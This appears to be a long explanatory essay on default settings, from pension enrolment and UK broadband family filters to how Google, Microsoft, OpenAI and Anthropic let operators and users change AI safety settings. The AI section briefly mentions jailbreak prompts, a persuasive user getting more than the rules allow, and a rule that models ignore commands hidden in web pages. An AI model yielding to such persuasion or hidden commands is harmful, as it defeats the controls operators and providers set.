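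Pension enrolment rose by tens of percentage points among real employees, and Sky's filter figures also showed a large change, so the case for strong default effects does not depend on these corrections. The disputed averages are more a reason to doubt that a small laboratory result will hold for a new product.

### When people leave a default

Some people leave a default because it suits them badly. At the company Carroll and colleagues studied, employees who chose high savings rates had generally joined the plan sooner than those who chose low ones. The default of saving nothing was further from what they wanted, so they had more reason to act. If strong preferences were the only reason people left, those who stayed with a default would mostly be people who didn't mind it.

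Businesses can get people to leave a default. In the law review article *When Nudges Fail*, Willis (2013) calls a default sticky if more people stay with it than would have chosen it otherwise, and slippery if it fails to keep them. Willis's main example is the bank overdraft, which lets customers spend more than they have in their account, usually for a fee. American rules stopped banks from charging certain overdraft fees unless the customer had agreed to the service. This protected customers by default, but banks earned money from every customer who opted in.

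Banks were well placed to persuade customers, since they ran the accounts and designed the forms. In *When Nudges Fail* (2013), a summary for the blog Credit Slips, Willis wrote that banks made keeping the default more of a burden than leaving it. Effort usually keeps people in the default, but here a tired or hurried customer could escape the nuisance by agreeing to the fees.

The people who opt out may also be the ones the default was supposed to protect. Customers who often run out of money bring in the most fees, so a bank has the most reason to persuade them to opt out. The result could therefore be bad even with a low opt-out rate, if the few who left had the most to lose.

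Willis expects defaults to fail when a company has a strong interest in moving people out of them and can reach those people directly. Moving them is easier when they find the decision confusing and are unsure what they want. Pension enrolment was different because employers, pension firms and most employees benefited when more people joined. Sky's filter was closer to the pension case, since Sky had chosen the default itself and had no obvious way to earn money from customers who turned the filter off.

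Regulators can try to make a default harder to undermine. They could forbid companies to treat customers worse for keeping it, or require people to keep it for a set period before opting out. For some home loans, American rules already require borrowers to pay their taxes and insurance through the lender for a year before they can opt out. Willis thinks such rules would often restrict choice so much that defaults would lose most of their original appeal. Rules about how companies describe the choice also face limits from American protections for commercial speech.

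### How to choose the least harmful default

Carroll and colleagues built a mathematical model of when each design is best. In their model, everyone has an ideal setting, and the further their actual setting is from it, the more they lose each month. Changing the setting takes time and effort, and the amount varies from month to month, so it can make sense to wait for an easier month. People also procrastinate, waiting longer than they themselves would think wise.

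If someone loses an amount *L* each month and has a chance *p* of getting round to the change in any month, they can expect to wait (1 − *p*) ÷ *p* months. With *c* as the average cost of changing at the time they act, their total expected loss is

*c* + *L* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*.

For procrastinators, a slightly unsuitable default can do more harm than a very unsuitable one. Suppose a setting loses somebody 1 point a month, and the chance of their changing it in any month is 5 per cent. They can expect to lose 19 points before they act, plus the points it takes to change the setting. Someone whose setting loses them 5 points a month might change it at once and lose only the points it takes to change.

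In the model, the best design depends on how much people's preferences differ and how much they procrastinate. If most people want roughly the same thing, the best default is in the middle of what they want. If they want different things and procrastinate a lot, requiring an active choice is better because everyone has to act straight away. If they want different things but procrastinate only a little, the best default can lie near one end of the range, because it suits some people well and is so wrong for others that they opt out quickly. Many opt-outs therefore do not by themselves prove that a default is bad, although Sunstein and Thaler, who popularised nudging, had suggested that a good default keeps opt-outs low.

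The model assumes that people know what is best for them. Carroll and colleagues think this assumption is reasonable for how much to save, but not for which investments to buy, where they prefer a well-chosen default. Filters fall in between, because parents usually know their own children better than a broadband company does, but few can judge how accurate a filter is.

### An example with 100 households

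A simpler version of the model illustrates the choice for a family filter. The numbers are invented, and the points measure harm over one year.

Of 100 households, 40 have children who would benefit from the filter, and each of these loses 10 points if it is off. The other 60 have no use for it, and each loses 3 points if it is on, because it blocks pages they want to see. Every household with the filter on also loses 1 point because of wrongly blocked sites. A household loses 2 points if it changes the setting later, and half of each group never notice there is anything to change. A household loses 1 point if it answers a question at sign-up, and everyone answers correctly.

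With the filter off by default, 20 families notice and turn it on. Each loses 2 points for the trouble and 1 for wrong blocks, for a total of 60. The other 20 families stay unprotected and lose 200 points between them, which brings the total harm to 260.

With the filter on by default, the 40 families lose 40 points between them to wrong blocks. Thirty of the other households turn it off and lose 60 points between them doing so. The remaining 30 never notice and lose 4 points each, or 120. The total loss is 220 points.

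With an active choice, all 100 households lose 1 point each answering the question, and the 40 families lose another 40 points in total to wrong blocks. The total is 140, so active choice does the least harm. The other rows in the table change one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Off by default | On by default | Active choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 260 | 220 | 140 |
| The filter never blocks a site wrongly | 240 | 150 | 100 |
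| Wrong blocks cost 4 points, not 1 | 320 | 430 | 260 |
| Changing the setting costs 6 points, not 2 | 340 | 280 | 140 |
| Only turning the filter off costs 6 points | 260 | 280 | 140 |
| Only 20 households benefit, not 40 | 130 | 260 | 120 |
| A family without the filter loses 3 points, not 10 | 120 | 220 | 140 |
| Answering the question costs 3 points, not 1 | 260 | 220 | 340 |

The error rate matters more when the filter is on by default, because more households then use it. The two defaults do equal harm when wrong blocks account for 1.8 points of it. Above that, off is the better default. The case for turning a filter on by default is therefore much stronger if it is accurate than if it is strict and makes many mistakes.

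Making the setting harder to change increases the harm under both defaults. If the difficulty of changing it rose to 6 points, households that don't want the filter would keep it, because the filter harms them by only 4 points. Retention would be 100 per cent, which a company could mistake for satisfaction. If turning the filter on remains easy and only turning it off becomes harder, the ranking of the two defaults reverses. British mobile networks have this arrangement because they require an age check to remove the filter.

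Active choice does well in most rows because the table assumes that people read the question. Suppose instead that the half who never notice settings also skip the question, without any burden to themselves. If skipping leaves the filter off, the total harm rises from 140 to 270, slightly worse than having no question. If skipping turns the filter on, the total is 210.

The 10-point loss for a family without a filter is the number with the weakest evidence. The Oxford surveys suggest the loss is smaller for teenagers, and if it is 3 points, leaving the filter off does the least harm. The loss could be much larger for younger children.

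## The case for and against choosing defaults for other people

Adding up harm across 100 households can show which default does the least damage, but not whether a company or a government is entitled to choose for those households. Philosophers and economists disagree about that, and the answer depends partly on whom the default is meant to protect.

### Two meanings of soft paternalism

The philosopher John Stuart Mill's harm principle, set out in *On Liberty* (1859), holds that society may use force against a person only to prevent harm to others, not for that person's own good. Mill thought adults usually know their own interests better than anyone who might interfere. He did not apply the principle to children. He also thought that if someone was unknowingly about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there was no time to warn them, a passer-by could pull them back, since the person does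 not want to fall into the river.

Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher, developed this idea in *Harm to Self* (1986). Soft paternalism, as he defined it, allows interfering with a risky choice when the choice isn't really voluntary, for example because the person is misinformed or drunk. It also allows interfering for long enough to find out whether the choice is voluntary. Hard paternalism allows overriding a competent adult's informed choice for that adult's own good. Feinberg defended soft paternalism and rejected hard paternalism.

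Many writers now use "soft paternalism" to mean nudging, which differs from Feinberg's sense. Pulling someone off a bridge is soft in his sense even though it uses force, which nudges do not. A pre-ticked filter uses no force, but it also steers customers who would have made a voluntary, well-informed choice without it. Lichtenberg, who uses the newer meaning, says soft paternalism assumes that we can at least sometimes say what is in a person's best interests, and that every way of presenting a choice pushes people in some direction.

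### Why some default is unavoidable

The best-known argument that no presentation is neutral comes from the economist Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein, in *Libertarian Paternalism* (2003). They imagined the director of a company cafeteria who learns that the order of the food affects what people take. The director could arrange it to make customers better off, arrange it at random, or try to make them as fat as possible. Few people would defend the last two. Putting the fruit before the desserts doesn't force anyone to eat it, so Thaler and Sunstein called this kind of steering "libertarian paternalism".

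Similarly, a broadband provider has to start its filter either on or off, and off is no more natural than on. The provider could instead make customers choose, but that is also a design decision, and some customers would rather not choose.

However, a provider that has to pick a starting setting does not have to make that setting hard to change. Thaler and Sunstein treated this as a further step, like moving desserts to another spot so that diners have to get up for them. They accepted it because some diners want help resisting, provided that the desserts are easy to find and still allowed. A filter that the account holder can remove in a few minutes meets those conditions. A mobile filter that an adult can remove only by showing a passport is harder to defend as a nudge, and the networks need another justification, such as preventing children from removing it.

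For planners who can't measure welfare directly, Thaler and Sunstein suggested choosing what most people would choose if they had to, requiring people to choose, or picking the default that the fewest people leave. Britain's figures for all customers do not support default-on under any of these rules. When BT asked its existing customers, 5 per cent took up the controls, while about 30 per cent of the customers Sky contacted ended up with no filtering, so more people left "on" than left "off". Parents alone might have behaved differently, and the figures depend on how each company put the question. Thaler and Sunstein acknowledged that if people's choices depend on the starting point, a planner cannot use those choices to decide what the starting point should be.

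### Asymmetric paternalism

Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003), in *Regulation for Conservatives*, proposed a test called asymmetric paternalism. A policy passes if it greatly helps people who would otherwise make a mistake and does little or no harm to everyone else. Korobkin (2009), in *Libertarian Welfarism*, used airbags to illustrate the harm the test is meant to avoid. A law has to require airbags in all cars or in none, so a mandate harms buyers who had good reason to spend the money on something else. Letting people decline the help avoids much of that harm.

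Suppose a share *p* of customers would make a mistake without a default. The default benefits each of them by *B* and harms each of the others by *C*, so it does more good than harm if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. If 20 customers in 100 gain 10 points each, the other 80 can lose up to 2.5 points each before the default does more harm than good. Asymmetric paternalism also requires the loss to each of the others to be small. A loss of 2.4 points each would leave a small overall gain, but 80 people would lose heavily to prevent other people's mistakes.

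Whether a filter is justified depends mostly on how much it burdens people who don't need it. A childless adult who never sees a block page is almost unaffected, but having to send off a passport to opt out may be a serious burden. Owners of wrongly blocked websites are often not the provider's customers, so a calculation that covers only customers leaves out their losses.

### Whether defaults bypass people's judgement

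In 2010 the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch argued that a nudge can leave people free to choose and still reduce their autonomy, meaning their control over how they evaluate and choose. They wrote that attempts to undermine this control are on their face "as threatening to liberty, broadly understood, as is overt coercion" (quoted in Gingerich 2015).

Defaults are easy to criticise because they work partly through inattention. If Sky's customers kept a filter because they never noticed it, the company used their inattention to get the result it wanted, and the 70 per cent retention rate is weak evidence of whether they agreed.

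Thaler and Sunstein would answer that inattention affects the result whichever default a company picks. Hausman and Welch, quoted by Collins in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, responded that even if people would have chosen just as badly without the nudge, "calculated shaping of choices still imposes the will of one agent on another". They accepted that ordinary persuasion is not purely rational either, since a soft smile may be what makes it succeed. But they thought that taking advantage of someone's inattention differs importantly from offering them facts and arguments.

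Sunstein (2016), in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, replied to critics of nudges that many nudges help people do what they already want to do. A default can also save people's attention for decisions they care about more. This is a good reply in the case of a parent who wants a filter and hasn't got round to setting one up, but a weak one in the case of someone who would object if they found out the filter was on.

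Telling people about the default addresses much of the objection. Sky's emails and block-page notices informed customers who read them, but not households that missed both. Requiring an active choice avoids the problem if people read the question.

### Whether planners know what people want

Mill's claim that people know their own interests best is partly empirical. Thaler and Sunstein cited a study in which employees compared the likely retirement income from their own portfolios with that from their colleagues' average and median portfolios, without knowing which was which. Only 20 per cent preferred their own portfolio to the median one. Sunstein added in The New York Review of Books that overly optimistic people may neglect sensible precautions, and that outsiders may know the real risks better.

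A planner can know the risks without knowing what people want. Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, argued that preferences are often "ill-formed", which helps explain why defaults influence people so much. Ill-formed preferences also make it harder to claim that a default gives people what they would have chosen without their mistakes. Hausman (2022) raises this problem in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, arguing that people often lack the stable underlying preferences that a planner is supposed to serve.

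Planners also make mistakes. Glaeser (2006), in *Paternalism and Psychology*, pointed out that companies and lawyers spend heavily on shaping beliefs, and a lobbyist who wants to change a default needs to persuade only a few officials. Supporters of nudging reply that an opt-out limits the damage from a bad default, but it does so only for people who notice the default and can change it.

The knowledge objection applied strongly to Sky's decision to turn its filter on automatically. Sky did not know which homes had children, and researchers had little evidence that filters protected them. Parents knew their children's ages and habits. The objection would be weaker if a provider first asked whether young children lived in the home and turned the filter on by default only if they did.

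### Private companies as planners

The cafeteria director is easy to trust because customers can see where the fruit is. Open Rights Group complained that private companies were deciding what was suitable for under-18s without oversight or regard for actual harm. The group found that filters had blocked specialist wine merchants but not supermarkets selling the same wine. Before the 2012 consultation, Bradwell, one of its campaigners, reported that three mobile networks were blocking Conciliation Resources, a peace charity partly funded by the British government. O2 had classified the charity's website as pornography.

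Companies can reply that dissatisfied customers may remove the filter or switch providers, but this doesn't help the charity or the wine merchant, whose sites remain blocked for everyone else. The mobile networks partly address this problem by allowing appeals to the British Board of Film Classification. Open Rights Group, despite its criticisms, considered these appeals better than the earlier arrangement.

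*The Power to Nudge* (2017) examines the related worry that nudging may give officials power that citizens cannot check, which would make citizens less free even if officials used it kindly. It argues that openness and democratic control can solve this problem, and that public nudging can restrain companies, which already nudge people in ways nobody controls. Britain's broadband filters did not meet these conditions, because ministers negotiated them in private and the broadband companies' suppliers kept their criteria secret.

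Some critics fear that mild measures lead to harsher ones. *About this Issue*, in the libertarian magazine Cato Unbound, warned that proposals ranging "from mild to downright intrusive" lay behind friendly books about nudging. Britain moved from active choice in 2011 to pre-ticked boxes, then to Sky's automatic filters, and in 2025 to compulsory age checks. However, the order of events does not prove that one step caused the next, and Australia abandoned its plan for compulsory filtering.

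### Protecting children, adults and other people

In lectures at Yale in 2012, Sunstein called objections to optional paternalism plausible but "unhelpfully abstract", because they depend on facts that vary from case to case. With filters, the most important fact is whom the setting protects. The British debate often failed to distinguish between protecting children, protecting adults from their own choices, and protecting third parties.

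If an adult who lives alone understands the risks of gambling and still wants to gamble, refusing to remove their filter's block on gambling sites is hard paternalism, which Mill and Feinberg both rejected. The adult therefore has a right to opt out. Sunstein, in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, also accepts that people who reject a nudge may have good reasons.

Adults may still choose to bind themselves, for instance by asking for a block they can't undo for a month. A short delay can also fit Feinberg's view if it helps establish that a choice is voluntary. Some writers go further and defend coercive paternalism, and Sunstein names Sarah Conly, Ryan Bubb and Richard Pildes as examples. He says that very strong evidence, as with seat belts, might justify a mandate. The evidence for home filters is far weaker than the evidence for seat belts.

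A filter would offer a 7-year-old little protection if the child could turn it off, so someone else, usually a parent, has to hold the right to opt out. In *Promotion and protection of the right to freedom of opinion and expression*, United Nations expert La Rue (2014) supports leaving this decision to parents. He argued that blanket bans by governments are unnecessary when parents and schools can use software, and that such bans conflict with the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child by overriding parents' judgement. But parents hold this power for the child's benefit, and under the convention children have a right to freedom of expression even within the family.

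People may not have a right to opt out of a setting that protects third parties. Someone who removes a block on child abuse images can't consent on behalf of the children in them. Sunstein says that where behaviour harms others, nudges "are not enough". The harm principle permits interference in such cases, but a block is worthwhile only if it reduces the harm without placing an unacceptable burden on people with a legitimate reason for access. Blocking a list of child abuse sites is easy to justify because almost nobody has such a reason. The case for blocking software that criminals use to break into computers is less clear, since security researchers need it too.

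A single household filter often serves several of these purposes. It may block pornography to protect a child and also keep it from the adults in the home. Separate settings for each device would let a parent protect the child while adults choose for themselves. Open Rights Group preferred filters on individual devices partly because they can be adapted to a particular child.

### Older teenagers and adults who don't control the connection

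A 17-year-old is still a child under the UN convention, but has very different needs from a 7-year-old. La Rue wrote that as children mature, they should exercise more of their rights and their parents should guide them less. Young people who get no practice in making decisions can't reasonably be expected to be independent on their eighteenth birthday. Open Rights Group added that 16- and 17-year-olds in Britain could already have sex, work or join the army, yet many filters applied one standard to everyone under 18.

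Leaving the decision entirely to parents also fails some teenagers. If a filter blocks an advice site, a gay 16-year-old can get it unblocked only by telling the parent who controls the account, who may be the person they are afraid to tell. One remedy is a short list of sites that no household filter may block. This would slightly reduce parents' control but let children get help without asking permission. Britain's working group on overblocking agreed to exempt ChildLine, a telephone and online counselling service for children, and other emergency support for young people. A broader list could include sexual health and identity services.

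Adults who share a connection have a stronger claim. A lodger or partner is as entitled to decide as the account holder, but only the account holder can change the filter setting. For the other adults, a nominally optional filter works like compulsory blocking.

Participants in research for Ofcom's *Net neutrality review* in 2022 generally saw parental controls as the right of whoever was in charge of the premises. That view is reasonable in a café or an office, where people can wait until they get home. It is less convincing in someone's own home, especially if the account holder is an abusive partner and the blocked site offers help with domestic violence. Other adults in the home could have their own unfiltered devices, or at least be able to unblock a site without involving the account holder.

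### The 2012 consultation

The UK Government consulted the public on these choices in the summer of 2012. It received 3,509 responses, 757 of them from self-identified parents. It asked about three systems in separate questions, so people could support more than one or reject them all.

| System | All respondents in favour | Parents in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic blocking, which customers could ask to have removed | 14% | 35% |
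| Questions about what children may see, with no answers selected | 9% | 13% |
| The same questions, with blocking of pornography and similar content pre-selected | 7% | 15% |

None of the three systems had majority support, even among parents, though voluntary organisations strongly favoured automatic blocking. The respondents were self-selected, but their comments show what people objected to.

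Many people disliked even an active choice. In comments on the broadband companies' code of practice, 246 people called its approach an enforced choice. Thaler and Sunstein had made a similar point about forced choices but did not consider it a decisive objection.

The strongest argument for turning filters on by default concerned children whose parents would never look for the settings or answer a question about them. An opt-in does nothing for these children, and an active choice helps only if someone in the household takes it seriously. The government acknowledged that some children live in families where their safety is a low priority.

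Its expert advisers nevertheless opposed default filtering. They argued that filters would miss some harmful material, block useful sites about sexual health and identity, and do nothing about bullying or grooming. Parents might also rely on the filter and stop paying attention to what their children did online. This last concern was plausible, but the government cited no evidence for it, and it mattered little for parents who already paid no attention.

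In December 2012 ministers said they wanted a system that did not impose a solution on adults without children. Seven months later Cameron announced pre-ticked boxes, which resembled the last system in the table, the one with the least support overall. Sky later switched on its filter in homes with and without children, which ministers had wanted to avoid.

### The privacy cost of asking

Some respondents objected to having to ask for a filter's removal. When a filter is on by default, an adult who wants unfiltered access has to tell the provider, which then has a record of the request. Because the filter is best known for blocking pornography, the request may look like an admission of wanting to view it, even if the customer only wanted to read a brewery's website.

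When a filter is on by default, only the households that opt out leave a record of having asked. An active choice also creates a record, but everyone has to answer, so a "no" doesn't single anybody out. If 30 in 100 households remove a default filter, little can be inferred about any of them, but if only 2 do, those 2 stand out. Opting out is therefore more embarrassing when few people do it, which may help keep people in the default.

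Requiring proof of age adds to the burden of opting out because it ties the request to an identity document. People who don't control the account have to ask someone they live with, which can be harder than telling a company.

### Children's access to information

La Rue's 2014 report warned that vague definitions of harmful information, including those used to set internet filters, could keep children from honest, age-appropriate information about sex and drugs. This could make them more vulnerable. La Rue also objected to governments using child protection to restrict what adults could read, citing Russia's 2013 law against "propaganda of non-traditional sexual relations".

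La Rue argued that any restriction on expression should rest on a clear law, serve a legitimate purpose, and be necessary and proportionate. Britain's broadband filters were hard to judge by this test. The companies had agreed to them under pressure from ministers, so the government got much of the effect of a law without having to write one that could pass the test. But parents could remove the filters, which made them much less restrictive than the state bans that worried La Rue most.

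### The dispute over net neutrality

In November 2015 the European Union agreed net neutrality rules that require internet providers to treat all traffic equally. Providers may block content in their networks only under an exception, such as to comply with a law. Parliament passed section 104 of the *Digital Economy Act 2017* to keep the filters going. It allows a provider to "prevent or restrict access" to content if its terms of service permit this. Baroness Jones, who supported the aim, told the House of Lords during the debate that "to some extent we are taking all of this on trust."

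Open Rights Group argued that the new section did not make the filters legal. It cited Andrus Ansip, a European commissioner, who had said that an internet service whose terms restricted access to particular content would break the rules, even if the customer could turn the restriction off. On that reading, network-level filters would break the rules even with an opt-out. Filters on a customer's own device were not affected, because the rules apply to the provider's network.

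Ofcom, which enforces the rules in Britain, accepted part of this argument in its 2022 review. Section 104 allows providers to filter but does not oblige them to, so the exception for complying with a law does not apply. This left "a degree of legal uncertainty". Ofcom still expected to keep enforcement against sensibly used parental controls a low priority, because customers valued the controls and the government supported them. It also agreed that customers should "always actively consent" to filtering. Sky's decision to turn filters on for people who had not replied is hard to reconcile with that standard.

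Ofcom's *Net neutrality annual monitoring report 2024* notes that the European rules remained part of British law after the UK left the EU. The filters have therefore continued largely because Ofcom has chosen not to act against them.

In July, Ofcom (2026) clarified that providers may have more room to block harmful material for all customers, outside parental controls. Its earlier guidance had mentioned fraud and intimate images shared without consent, which harm third parties. It added content that encourages suicide or self-harm as a possible example, provided the blocking is proportionate, targeted and based on evidence. Ofcom said it would also consider whether website owners and users had a clear way to report mistaken blocks.

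Suicide content mainly endangers the person viewing it, so the harm principle gives little support for denying a competent adult an opt-out. Feinberg's soft paternalism is a better defence, because someone in a crisis may not be choosing voluntarily. But a block with no opt-out also stops researchers and bereaved parents, whose choices are voluntary.

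## Who can change the safety settings of current AI systems

Only the account holder in a British household could change the broadband filter, whereas the provider, the operator and the user each control part of an AI system's protections. Four large companies publish documents that set out who may change what. Google and Microsoft offer operators filters with adjustable thresholds. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly describe how their models should respond to instructions, so operators change the behaviour by writing instructions.

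### Google's filters start off

Operators reach Google's Gemini models through an API, which lets one company's software send requests to another's. Google's *Safety settings* lists five categories of filter that an operator can adjust. Four cover harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material and dangerous content (material that promotes or enables dangerous activities). Google has added a fifth for "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get past the filters. Google's cloud platform for businesses has only the first four, according to *Safety and content filters*.

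For each category, the filter rates the probability that a text is unsafe as negligible, low, medium or high. The operator chooses the rating at which blocking starts.

| Setting | What the filter blocks |
|---|---|
| Off | Nothing |
| Block few | High probability |
| Block some | Medium or high probability |
| Block most | Low, medium or high probability |

The adjustable safety filters for Gemini 2.5 and later models are off by default in every category, because Google considers the models safe enough for most uses without them. An operator that never changes the settings still gets the behaviour Google trained into the model, but no adjustable filtering.

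The ratings measure how likely a text is to be unsafe, not how much harm it could do. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability rating than "The robot slashed me up", although many people would think the second more severe. On the cloud platform, the API by default also scores severity and blocks a text if either score reaches the threshold. The platform's web console uses probability alone, so the same threshold can block different texts depending on whether the operator sets it in the API or the console.

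Operators cannot turn off Google's block on content that endangers children. The company's cloud platform also has fixed filters for child sexual abuse material and some personal information.

One list in the cloud documentation still gives "medium and above" as the default threshold, which contradicts the rest of the page. An operator that read only that list could wrongly believe its app had a filter running.

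### Microsoft's filters start on

Microsoft's Azure cloud service hosts models from OpenAI, Meta, DeepSeek, Mistral and other companies, and adds its own filter for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The filter grades the severity of each text as safe, low, medium or high. According to Microsoft, by default it blocks anything graded medium or high, in both the user's prompt and the model's answer.

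Any customer can make Microsoft's filter stricter, so that it also blocks low-severity text, or looser, so that it blocks only high-severity text. Customers can set different thresholds for prompts and answers. They need Microsoft's approval to turn a category off or to use "annotate only", a mode that labels harmful text without blocking it. Microsoft accepts applications only from "managed customers" and says that nobody can currently become one.

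The newer version of the service keeps this restriction. Customers can replace the four main controls with looser ones, but Microsoft lets only approved managed customers delete them. The loosest filter a new customer can set therefore blocks only high-severity text.

Within the customer's company, only people with an account owner's permissions can create a new filter configuration. Microsoft also lets administrators set minimum controls on all the models their company runs.

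Two mistakes in the instructions for Microsoft's filter could lead a customer, such as someone building a children's app, to weaken the filter while trying to strengthen it. Microsoft calls the low threshold "least restrictive" and the high threshold "most restrictive", but the low threshold blocks the most text and the high threshold blocks the least. A separate guide advises customers to start with a restrictive filter by choosing higher severity thresholds, which would make it looser.

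Requests can also go unfiltered when the filter is down or too slow. Microsoft then lets the request through and attaches an error message to the response. An operator can program its app to withhold any response with that message, but an operator that doesn't know about the message will pass on unfiltered text.

### OpenAI's levels of authority

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) gives every rule and instruction a level of authority and calls operators "developers".

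| Level | Who can override a rule at this level | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody | No help with making biological weapons |
| System | Only OpenAI, for instance for a particular product or age group | No extreme gore, except in contexts such as art, news or science |
| Developer | Operators | An operator's own instruction to discuss only cooking |
| User | Operators and users, if they say so explicitly | No insults, unless a user asks for a comic "roast" |
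| Guideline | Operators and users, explicitly or through context | No swearing, unless a user asks for a realistic pirate |

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the root and system rules as hard rules and the rest, which make up the majority, as defaults.

The model is meant to rank conflicting instructions by source. It should drop any instruction that conflicts with one from a higher level, or that a later instruction at the same level has replaced, and follow the rest. If a homework app tells the model to keep stories suitable for 12-year-olds, a pupil can't cancel that instruction. If the app has given no instruction about violence, the model should follow the pupil's own request, subject to OpenAI's rules. Text in a web page or an attached document normally has no authority, so the model should ignore a command hidden there.

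OpenAI puts as many rules as it can at the guideline level, partly to "avoid being paternalistic". Context alone can change these rules, so a user may loosen one without knowing it existed. OpenAI wants an explicit instruction before the model departs from its defaults on truthfulness and objectivity, so that these don't change unnoticed.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. According to Fortune (2026), Claude uses the constitution's principles during training to criticise and revise its own answers.

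Anthropic says Claude should take into account instructions from Anthropic itself, operators and users. Operators may adjust Claude's default behaviour within Anthropic's policies, and users may adjust it within what the operator allows. An operator can give its users more freedom than they have by default, but no more than it has itself. Claude is supposed to be more cautious about instructions that loosen its behaviour than about those that tighten it.

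Claude has a few hard constraints that apply whatever anyone says, such as never giving meaningful help with a bioweapons attack. Anthropic may also issue more specific guidelines, for example on medical advice or cybersecurity requests, and Claude should put these ahead of general helpfulness.

The constitution relies more on judgment than the Model Spec does. The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* presents an article in which Shany calls the constitution a meaningful contribution to transparency, although many parts state broad principles rather than clear rules. Shany notes that the constitution generally ranks Anthropic's own interests above those of operators and users. OpenAI is similarly open about its interests, and lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as one of the Model Spec's three goals.

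OpenAI's and Anthropic's hierarchies both depend on training the model to recognise who is speaking and whether that person may change its behaviour. This lets the model take account of context, but a persuasive user may get more than the rules allow. "Never" in either document describes the company's aim and doesn't guarantee what the model will do. When a Gemini operator sets a threshold, ordinary software applies it, and a user can't change it through persuasion.

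### One violent scene in four systems

Suppose a novelist uses a small company's writing app and asks for a detailed, bloody account of a stabbing. The company is the operator and could have built the app on any of the four systems.

Gemini's adjustable filters check a novel's stabbing scene only if the operator has turned them on. None has a category for violence, so the dangerous content filter is the most likely to block the scene. A fictional stabbing doesn't obviously promote danger, but Google suggests that video game makers might want to loosen this filter for their dialogue, which implies that it can block fiction. Even with every filter off, Gemini may decline to write the scene, though the operator can try to change that with standing instructions.

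On Azure, whether the filter blocks a novelist's violent scene depends on how it is written. Microsoft grades violence in fiction as low if the scene doesn't glorify it, so the default filter should allow it. It grades graphic violence "at medium intensity" as medium, along with text that shows the attacker in a positive light. A chapter narrated by a proud murderer might fit both descriptions. The filter would then block it unless the operator had raised the threshold to high, which operators can do without approval.

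Azure's filter may also miss that the scene is fiction, because it checks the user's latest message and a novelist may have explained the plot several messages earlier. Microsoft tells customers who get unexpected results to check whether missing context, such as a fictional setting, would change the grade.

The rule on extreme gore in OpenAI's Model Spec doesn't cover an ordinary stabbing. If the scene is gory enough, the rule applies, and neither the operator nor the novelist can override it. However, the rule has an exception for artistic contexts, so the novelist can get the scene by making clear that it belongs to a novel. These details are from the October 2025 version, but the summaries of the December 2025 and August 2026 updates in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention no change to the rule for adults.

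Anthropic's constitution gives violence in fiction as an example of something an operator may ask Claude to write. A novelist using Claude could also ask for it directly, if the operator hasn't ruled it out. Claude can still decline if the context suggests a problem, for instance if the user appears to be a child.

| System | Starting position | Who could loosen it | Who could tighten it |
|---|---|---|---|
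| Gemini API | Adjustable filters off | The operator, through instructions to the model | The operator |
| Azure | Medium and high severity blocked | The operator, but only as far as "high" without approval | The operator or its company's administrators |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Extreme gore only in contexts such as art | Only OpenAI, though the novelist can supply the context | The operator, or the novelist for their own chat |
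| Anthropic's constitution | Claude judges from the context | The operator, or the novelist if the operator allows it | The operator, or the novelist for their own chat |

The novelist might not find out why a scene was missing, because the operator decides what to show on the screen. Google and Microsoft send an error code to the operator's software, which could then display "Our violence filter blocked this scene" or just "Something went wrong". If the app displays text as the model writes it, Azure's filter can cut the scene off halfway through a paragraph. By contrast, British broadband customers usually saw a notice that a filter had blocked the site.

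OpenAI expects its models to be open about instructions they can't follow, and Anthropic expects Claude to tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why. But OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know about the operator's instructions. A novelist who asks for a violent scene and gets a tame one may assume that the model writes badly, not knowing that the operator told it to avoid blood. OpenAI promises transparency about important rules in its own products, such as ChatGPT, and encourages operators to do the same, but doesn't require it.

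### Reasons to start filters on or off

The best argument for leaving filters off by default is that operators know their audience. A company that checks social media posts for threats needs a model that can read them. A crime-writing app and a children's story app need opposite settings, and Google can't tell which one an operator is building. Parents similarly knew more than Sky, which turned on its filter without knowing which homes had children.

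Leaving filters off by default also makes more sense when the model is well trained. In an invented example, a model gives 100 unsuitable answers in a million, and a filter catches 80 of them but wrongly blocks 0.5 per cent of the harmless answers, or about 5,000. If the model gave ten times as many unsuitable answers, the filter would stop 800 and wrongly block about the same number of harmless ones. The developer of a children's app might accept 5,000 wrong refusals even to stop only 80 unsuitable answers, but the developer of a writing app probably wouldn't.

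Filters also slow the system down. Microsoft estimates that each filter check adds 50 to 100 milliseconds, so checking both prompt and answer adds 100 to 200 milliseconds. For AI agents, which use other software to carry out tasks, Microsoft can also check each request to that software and each result. With one such request, the total rises to 200 to 400 milliseconds. Microsoft advises busy services to start with only the essential controls. The Australian filtering trial found a similar conflict between accuracy and speed.

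The argument for turning filters on by default concerns small operators that never open the settings. Two people building a homework app may copy Google's sample code and move on once it works. Their users then have no adjustable filter, although nobody decided that children should go without one. On Azure, they would get a medium filter by default.

Research on defaults suggests that many operators would keep the default settings, but the studies covered employees, shoppers and households. Professional programmers may be more willing than those groups to read the documentation. They may also follow the provider's advice, which both companies offer. Google tells operators to change its settings only if their application consistently requires it, which makes the default, Off, look like a recommendation.

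Google's default of "Off" is less risky than it sounds. An app built on Gemini with its filters off still has the model's safety training and Google's fixed protections, whereas a British home with its filter off had no filtering by the provider except the blocking of child abuse sites.

The default also affects who looks responsible when something goes wrong. If a chatbot on Azure gives a child a violent answer because the operator loosened the filter, the operator made a deliberate, traceable choice. If the same thing happens with a Google model whose filters were off by default, the operator can say that it followed Google's advice, and Google can say that the filter was available. *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry* makes Microsoft's customers responsible for ensuring that their apps comply with the company's code of conduct. This settles responsibility between Microsoft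 and the operator, but it doesn't help a parent who doesn't know about these documents.

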